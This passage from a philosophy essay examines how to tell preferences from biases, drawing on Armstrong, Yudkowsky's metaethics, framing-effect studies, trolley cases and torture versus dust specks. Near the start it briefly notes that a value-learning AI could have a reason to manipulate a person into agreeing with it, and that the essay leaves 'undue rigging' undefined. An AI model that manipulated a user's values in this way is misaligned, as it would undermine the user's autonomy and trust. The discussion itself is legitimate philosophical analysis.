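Resolutions end up with more influence than pleasures, but pleasures still have some. The AI would probably serve fruit on most days and might still serve cake on Joe's birthday.

For questions Clara hasn't thought about, the AI predicts how she would come to feel in many possible futures and again takes an average. If she would object to liposuction with a weight of 1 in half of them and 0 in the rest, her objection gets a weight of 0.5. Armstrong points out that she will live in only one of these futures, so the AI will act on a weight she doesn't hold. If she also wants to agree with the AI about her values, the AI has a reason to manipulate her into agreeing.

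The average includes only futures in which she forms her opinion without "undue rigging" by the AI. Armstrong calls the exact definition of undue rigging vitally important but leaves it for later work. Without that definition, the AI can't tell which futures to count, so his method still depends on separating reasoning from manipulation. Still, the method shows that an AI could give weight to both of Joe's values without declaring either an error.

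### Preferences that reasoning changes

In the 2011 discussion, Freeman held that if reasoning changes a preference, it was never a preference. This agrees with the reflection test about Fred, who never wanted box A for its own sake. But reflection can also add preferences. Sobel mentions someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it. Freeman could say that this person wanted delicious food all along and has only learned that pineapple is delicious.

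Clara is a harder case for Freeman. Suppose that on Monday her mild dislike of liposuction leads her to turn down an appointment with a surgeon, and on Tuesday she thinks the matter through. Her dislike survives if she happens to start with the marathon, but not if she starts with the washing machine. In the second case, Freeman has to say that she had no such preference on Monday, even though she was exactly the same on Monday in both cases.

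He could count something as a preference only if it survives every sensible order of reflection, in which case her dislike was never a preference. That definition is consistent, but her dislike did guide her choice on Monday. It seems more accurate to say that she had a preference, that reasoning might change it, and that whether anyone should have respected it on Monday is a separate question.

Correcting a false belief can also leave several possibilities open. Armstrong imagines someone who believes that humans have souls and pigs don't, and concludes that it is fine to eat pigs but wrong to defile the human body with liposuction. If she stops believing in souls, she may decide that what matters is the ability to think and suffer, and give up pork. She may instead decide that altering the body is fine, or keep both of her old rules because she sees them as natural and traditional. Freeman's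 procedure removes her false belief and looks for the preference underneath, but she could reasonably end up with any of these three views.

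## From a metaethical view to a verdict on a dilemma

The commenter who asked Freeman how to tell preferences from biases had been trying to use Yudkowsky's metaethics to resolve concrete moral dilemmas. On Yudkowsky's view, "right" refers to what our values pick out once we extrapolate them suitably. But people facing a dilemma usually have intuitions on both sides, so they can't use the view to resolve it until someone determines which intuitions belong to their values.

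### What Yudkowsky means by "right"

Yudkowsky set out the view in *The Meaning of Right* (2008), the main post in a long series on metaethics. He compares rightness to the remainder when you divide a number by 5. To someone whose brain worked out this remainder automatically whenever she saw a group of objects, 17 pebbles would look "2-ish", as would 7 pebbles or 2. She would be mistaken to think that 2-ishness was a physical thing attached to the pebbles. But 17 does leave a remainder of 2, and anyone who says it leaves 3 is wrong.

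Yudkowsky thinks our brains label things "right" in a similar way, except that the calculation is enormous. It covers whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much more. It also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them. Our present values therefore only approximate the ones we would have after hearing every argument, to the extent that those arguments would settle what we value.

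"Right" refers to this particular calculation, not to whatever the speaker wants at the time. If a pill made Yudkowsky want to kill people, killing them would still be wrong. This gives his view some of the attractions of an objective morality, since people can be mistaken about what is right, as slave owners were, and can learn more about it by arguing. He expects humans to agree about a lot because their minds are alike. For example, three people who find a pie will all think of dividing it into thirds. But he doesn't expect to convince every possible mind, since no moral argument would move a machine that wanted only to make paperclips.

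None of this settles a hard case, because nobody can write the calculation down or go through all the arguments. Yudkowsky himself says, "You will just have to argue it out," and adds that nobody can use the theory to settle debates without first building a friendly AI. A reader commenting on *The Meaning of Right* asked how we are supposed to determine what the values are, and what happens if we disagree.

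Yudkowsky does discuss how to treat a single intuition, using the example of someone who says that interracial marriage disgusts him and calls this his moral intuition. Yudkowsky replies that no general rule requires us to obey our intuitions, and that such a marriage hurts nobody if both partners consent. He is right about the marriage, but he has used one intuition to overrule another. His theory implies that consent should win if the full set of arguments would persuade us that it should, but it gives us no way to check whether they would. The case of Clara also suggested that the conclusion we reach can depend on the order in which we hear the arguments.

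### The same difficulty for other views

Other metaethical views run into the same problem, even with a case as easy as the man who finds interracial marriage disgusting.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist can say that the man is wrong, as he would be if he thought the earth was flat. But we can't inspect moral facts directly, so realists usually treat intuitions as evidence, and they need to know which ones are good evidence. A realist who says that disgust is a poor guide to the moral truth must have checked it against other intuitions that she trusts more, because she can't check it against the truth itself.

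She might appeal to a general principle instead, but this may be less of an independent check on her judgements about cases than it seems. According to Cushman and Greene (2011), people often make judgements that fit a well-known principle without being aware of the principle, and some of these patterns appear in early childhood. They conclude that our principles get their content from our judgements about cases.

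Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever results from applying some procedure to people's attitudes. T. M. Scanlon's procedure is to look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Before using it, we have to decide whether disgust at other people's marriages is a reasonable ground for rejecting a principle. Sharon Street starts instead from everything a person already values and asks what follows from it. Her starting point includes the man's disgust, which may remain if it fits well enough with his other attitudes. Anyone who appeals to an ideal adviser also has to decide which of the man's attitudes the adviser keeps.

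Expressivists think that someone who calls lying wrong is expressing disapproval of lying, not describing a fact about it. An expressivist can disapprove of the man's disapproval, and nearly all would. But suppose the man is torn, because he grew up with this disgust and has also come to believe that consent is what matters. Learning that both are attitudes doesn't help him decide which one to stand by.

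Metaethics affects what counts as a good reason for giving up an intuition. If moral facts exist independently of us, learning that we would have had an intuition whether or not it was true gives us reason to doubt it. An expressivist doesn't think there are such facts for her attitudes to get wrong, so she can learn that evolution made her love her children and go on loving them. But she may still drop an attitude if she learns what triggers it and doesn't approve of reacting to that. A psychological discovery can therefore count against an intuition even without realism.

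### Was metaethics ever meant to decide cases?

One could reply that the commenter expected too much, because particular cases are for applied ethics to decide. Mathematicians similarly disagree about what numbers are, yet nearly all accept the same proofs. Yudkowsky tells his readers to stop arguing about metaethics and return to their earlier moral argument. He needed a theory of rightness because he wanted to build a machine that would do what is right.

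This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects a metaethical theory just because it doesn't solve their dilemma. But mathematicians can get by without agreeing on what numbers are because they agree on how to check a proof, and people who disagree about ethics have no comparable method. In the 2011 discussion, one participant wanted a moral system that would support our "core intuitions", the ones that people largely agree on and that seemed particularly clear to him, such as that murder and stealing are wrong. Another answered that intuitions clash over abortion, euthanasia and experiments on animals, the subjects where people want help.

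How much this matters varies from case to case. Some verdicts stay the same whichever intuitions we treat as errors, while others reverse.

### The disease problem

In Tversky and Kahneman, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between programmes A and B, and another group of 155 chose between C and D:

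| Programme | Description | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| B | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 22% |
| D | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will die | 78% |

A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that the first description makes people think of the survivors as a gain, and people tend to prefer a certain gain to a gamble. The second makes them think of the dead as a loss, and people tend to gamble to avoid a certain loss.

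Almost any standard implies that someone who would choose A over B and D over C has made a mistake, since the wording doesn't affect who lives. It is much harder to say which choice is the mistake. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so if only the average matters, they are equally good and she may choose either. If she most wants to avoid everyone dying, she should choose the certain programme under both descriptions. If she can't accept giving up on 400 people when there is a chance of saving them all, she should gamble under both. Each attitude fits a utility function. If saving nobody has a utility of 0 and saving everybody has a utility of 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 1/3. Someone who assigns 0.4 to saving 200 people should then take the certain programme, and someone who assigns 0.3 should take the gamble.

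A different problem from the same article shows what it would take to identify the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of $1,000. The second was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. The most common pattern, chosen by 73 per cent, was to take the certain gain and gamble on the loss. Adding up the results gives the following:

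| Pair of choices | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Certain gain, gamble on the loss | Win $240 | Lose $760 |
| Gamble on the gain, certain loss | Win $250 | Lose $750 |

The second pair is $10 better whatever happens, and when another 86 people saw the totals, all of them chose it. Choosing the first pair is therefore a mistake for anyone who prefers more money to less. The two disease programmes can't be ranked this way, because the gamble turns out better than the other programme if it succeeds and worse if it fails.

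Kahneman later concluded that people have no underlying preference between the programmes that the wording could distort. If he is right, a health minister who wants to respect the public's preferences won't find a preference between the programmes by improving the questionnaire. She will have to decide for herself how much a chance of saving everyone is worth.

Some conflicts look similar but involve an influence that people readily reject. Voorhoeve (2009), in *Daniel Kahneman*, records a conversation about an experiment in which Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland asked people how much compensation to give a man whom a robber had shot in the arm at a grocery store. The median awards differed by $100,000 depending on whether the man was in his regular store or was trying another because his own was closed. The second story is more poignant because he so nearly wasn't there, but people who consider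 this explicitly don't think it justifies more money. So the two victims should get the same amount, and any reasonable way of sorting intuitions would support that verdict. Whether both should get the higher amount, the lower one or something in between is still open.

### Do philosophers do any better?

If framing effects came from carelessness or inexperience, we could rely on the intuitions of people who study moral dilemmas for a living. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, gave versions of the disease problem to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made that half wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

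| Chose the gamble in the first problem they saw | Philosophers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| When the options mentioned deaths | 79% | 83% |
| When the options mentioned people saved | 32% | 43% |

The philosophers were affected at least as much as the others. Reflection didn't reduce the effect, although people who had to reflect took nearly twice as long to answer. Expertise didn't reduce it either, even among the philosophers who described themselves as experts on framing effects.

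David Mandel has suggested that people may be responding sensibly to what the words imply. They might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which would make the certain programme better under the first description than under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. Each person answered a second problem with the opposite wording, and these second answers were closer to an even split. If people had been reading the numbers as minimums, we would expect the second answers to show the same pattern as the first.

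McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total. In experiments that gave each description to a different group, the average effect of wording was 0.50 standard deviations. Small studies with small effects seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.22. With an effect this modest, if we picked one person at random from each group, the difference between their judgments would go in the expected direction about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the wording had no effect.

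An earlier review concluded that moral intuitions are fairly reliable, because about 80 per cent of them don't change with the framing. McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups doesn't show how likely any one person is to change her mind. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make a similar point in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, where they tested the same people under different framings. This seems the better method, since someone deciding whether to trust her own intuition needs to know how often individuals contradict themselves.

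Some reported influences on moral judgement, such as disgust, have turned out to be weaker than framing. *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?* combined 50 results to test the popular claim that disgusting smells or tastes make people judge others more harshly. It found an effect of only 0.11 standard deviations, which disappeared after correction for publication bias.

McDonald and colleagues conclude that framing effects make it unsafe to accept a moral judgement on intuition alone, so we should support each judgement with an argument. That is good advice for a case like the disease problem, where rewording the question is easy. But it can't apply to every judgement, because an argument for a moral conclusion needs a moral premise. Someone who supports each premise with a further argument will eventually reach one that she accepts because it seems right.

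### Harming and failing to help

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. The philosopher Warren Quinn defended this distinction with two imaginary rescues. In the first, you have time to save either five people who are drowning or one person drowning elsewhere, but not both. In the second, you can reach the five only by driving over a man who is stuck in the road but otherwise safe. It seems permissible to save the five in the first case but not in the second, although doing so would leave one person dead and five alive in both.

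Horowitz argued in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* (1998) that Tversky and Kahneman's work on gains and losses can explain these intuitions. The lone swimmer is already about to die, so leaving him only forgoes a gain, whereas the man in the road would otherwise live, so his death is a loss. If our intuitions about the two rescues come from the same habit that made students ask so much for their coffee mugs, they may not be evidence of a moral difference.

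*Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction* (Kamm, 1998) considers whether this kind of psychology bears on moral theory at all. *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses* (Colombo, 2018) summarises Kamm's reply to Horowitz, which is that the two distinctions don't coincide and that the distinction between harming and not helping is not subject to the same framing effects.

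The distinction between losses and gains doesn't always match the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it. Suppose a man is standing on a rock and hasn't noticed a wave that will sweep him away. You could shout a warning but don't. In another version there is no wave, and you push him into the water. Measured from his current state, he loses his life in both versions, but pushing him still seems much worse. Horowitz could reply that we should measure losses from what would have happened if you hadn't been there. The wave would then have killed him anyway, so your silence only denies him a gain. But this baseline already separates what you cause from what you fail to prevent, so it relies on the distinction that loss aversion was supposed to explain.

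Others have questioned Horowitz's conclusion. *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory* (1999) argues that she overlooks the role of reflection on our first reactions in moral thinking. Dreisbach's *Impact of Psychological Research on Moral Theory* objects that nobody has shown that this psychology explains our intuitions about such hard cases better than moral principles do.

Colombo reverses the explanation, suggesting that people's moral views about harming might help to explain their answers to the disease problem. When people read that 400 will die under a programme, choosing it may feel like killing them. When they read that it will save 200, choosing it may feel like doing good and merely allowing the other deaths. We could test this by asking people which result they would rather hear about on the news, without having to choose a programme. If the wording still mattered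 as much, a reluctance to do harm could hardly be the reason. Colombo's suggestion also counts against Kamm's second claim, because it means that a change of wording can alter whether an act seems like harming or allowing harm.

The verdict on the man in the road depends on how we sort these intuitions. If the distinction expresses something we value, we should leave him alone and let the five drown. If it only reflects loss aversion, we should drive on, because five deaths are worse than one. But Colombo quotes the philosopher Fiona Woollard as saying that without the distinction, morality would have to become either much more permissive, letting us kill to protect our own projects, or much more demanding, requiring constant sacrifices to save strangers. Few people could accept either, which is a good reason to keep some version of the distinction. Loss aversion alone is not enough to overturn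 it, especially since loss aversion doesn't seem to explain the case of the man on the rock.

### The footbridge

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can pull a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people approve of pulling the switch. In the footbridge version, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people think that would be wrong.

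Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, explain such judgements with a dual-process model, in which a quick emotional response competes with slower reasoning about costs and benefits. Pushing someone to his death sets off a strong emotional response that pulling a switch does not. Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer have used this research to argue that we should discount the intuition against pushing. Singer argues that we evolved a horror of close-range violence, but not of killing with switches, because our ancestors could kill one another only at close range. He sees no reason why it should matter morally whether a method of killing was available a million years ago.

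Their argument has roughly this form:

1. The intuition that it is wrong to push the man is a response to how close and personal the killing is.
2. How close and personal a killing is makes no moral difference.
3. So the intuition is not evidence that pushing him is wrong.

Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the science adds nothing of substance to this argument. Scientists can support step 1, but step 2 is a moral claim, and no brain scan or account of evolution can establish it. Anyone who accepts it must rely on a moral intuition of their own. Berker is right that the argument needs step 2, but without experiments we may not know what our intuitions respond to, and so may never ask whether those things should matter morally. Kahneman tells Voorhoeve about people who open a window because a hypnotist told them to, then explain that the room felt warm. He thinks philosophers can be equally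 confident and mistaken when they introspect to explain an intuition.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study helps to test both steps. Their participants rated three ways of saving five people, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad):

| Version | What you do | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Send a runaway boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person | 3.7 |
| Drop | Pull a lever that drops one person into the boxcar's path | 4.5 |
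| Push | Push one person into its path with your hands | 5.3 |

Physical contact seems to account for about half of the difference between Switch and Push. Yet only 10 to 14 per cent of participants thought that harming one person to help several is worse if you do it face to face, and most thought it made no difference. Condemning Push more than Drop therefore looks like a bias by most participants' own standards.

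Discounting it would still leave the difference between Drop and Switch. Voorhoeve had predicted something like this when he told Kahneman that a trapdoor would still seem wrong, because it uses the man as a means to save the others. The person on the side track dies as a side effect. Roughly 50 to 60 per cent of participants agreed that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect. But their answers may depend partly on the cases they saw. Among non-philosophers, 60 per cent agreed after seeing Push but only 50 per cent after seeing Drop, although both cases use someone as a means.

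The order of the cases also affected the ratings. The proportion of participants who gave Push and Switch the same rating was 24 per cent when Switch came first and 45 per cent when Push did. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the proportion who rated their two cases the same rose from 26 to 56 per cent when Push or Drop came first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found this surprising, and still suspect that some experts' judgments are more stable. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed their findings about philosophers.

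Comparing the cases can make people more consistent without making them agree. Barak-Corren et al. (2016) found that people who considered both cases together tended to abandon the distinction between intended and incidental harm. Some decided that it was right to kill one person to save five in both cases, and others that it was wrong in both. The comparison didn't show them which of their original intuitions to give up.

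A meta-analysis by Rehren weakens one line of evidence for the dual-process model. It combined experiments that tried to change people's moral judgements by making them rely more on quick reactions or on slow reasoning. The average effect was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant, even for the most personal dilemmas. This doesn't affect the finding that people react to physical contact, which is what Greene and Singer most need.

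Kahneman thinks no sensible rule could justify the intuition against pushing the man, but he finds the act so repugnant that he won't give the intuition up. When Voorhoeve suggests that he should overcome his repugnance, Kahneman replies that his intuitions in favour of general theories are weaker than his intuition about this case. He says of his own views, "I believe coherence is impossible," and expects people who start from different intuitions to build different moral systems.

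Nearly every way of sorting preferences from biases implies that if you may not push the man, you may not drop him through a trapdoor either. Whether you may do either depends on whether the objection to using people counts as a value or a bias. Greene and Singer haven't shown that it is an error, because explaining an intuition doesn't discredit it, just as explaining the wish to punish didn't discredit that wish. Even the popular verdict on Switch is open to some doubt, because some thoughtful people conclude from comparing the cases that they shouldn't pull the switch.

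### Torture or dust specks

In 2007 Yudkowsky asked his readers whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a dust speck in their eye that bothers them for a moment. The number 3^^^3 is too large to picture. 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high.

Yudkowsky thinks the specks are worse. Many of his readers thought the torture was worse, and some said that no number of specks could equal it. People can accept everything in *The Meaning of Right* and still disagree about this, because they disagree about whether the calculation includes adding up tiny harms.

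His main argument starts from the claim that it is surely worse for a googol people (a 1 followed by 100 zeros) to be tortured for fifty years minus one second than for one person to be tortured for the full fifty years. Taking off another second and multiplying the number of victims by another googol makes it worse again. After about 1.6 billion such steps, the torture lasts only a second, and a few more steps reduce it to a dust speck. The number of victims then has about 158 billion digits, but it is still far smaller than 3^^^3. If each step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, the specks are worse than the torture.

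Someone who disagrees has to reject one of the steps or give up transitivity, as the philosopher Larry Temkin is prepared to do. Rejecting a step is uncomfortable because it means saying that it isn't worse for a googol times as many people to suffer almost exactly as much.

She could still be coherent, though. Suppose the torture has a badness of 1,000,000, while a single speck has a badness of 1 and each further speck adds less than the one before, so that the total never exceeds 1,000. This is a valid utility function, and it ranks any number of specks as better than the torture. By the standard of coherence, then, neither answer is a bias. But her function has odd results too. Once enough people have specks in their eyes, another victim's speck counts for almost nothing, although it bothers him as much as anyone else's bothers them. She would also have to accept a 1 in 2,000 chance of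 the torture, which has an expected badness of 500, to prevent specks with a total badness close to 1,000.

Defenders of adding up small harms also point out that we accept such trades all the time. The philosopher Alastair Norcross notes that a much lower speed limit would save lives and only inconvenience everyone else, yet hardly anyone thinks we must lower it that far. One could answer that drivers share the risk and the benefit, while the torture victim gets nothing in return. That difference may matter, but it concerns fairness, not whether small harms can add up.

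Cases with ordinary numbers also support the opposite intuition. Scanlon imagines that Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. To free him immediately, the staff would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Most people think they should interrupt it, however many millions are watching. Scanlon's explanation is that we should compare the complaints of individuals, and no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's.

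People who favour Jones or choose the specks may still be failing to grasp the numbers, like the shoppers who offered about as much for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. The two explanations predict different responses when the harms are equally serious. Someone who can't grasp large numbers should care little whether one person or a million people suffer shocks like Jones's. Someone who follows Scanlon can care a great deal about that difference and still refuse to weigh the shocks against missed football.

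Anyone can ask herself these questions. If she is unmoved by large numbers in every case, her choice of the specks is probably an error by her own standards, and she has good reason to change it. If she cares about numbers when people face similar harms, and still chooses the specks after following Yudkowsky's argument to the end, her choice seems to express a value, though she would still have to say which step of the argument she rejects.
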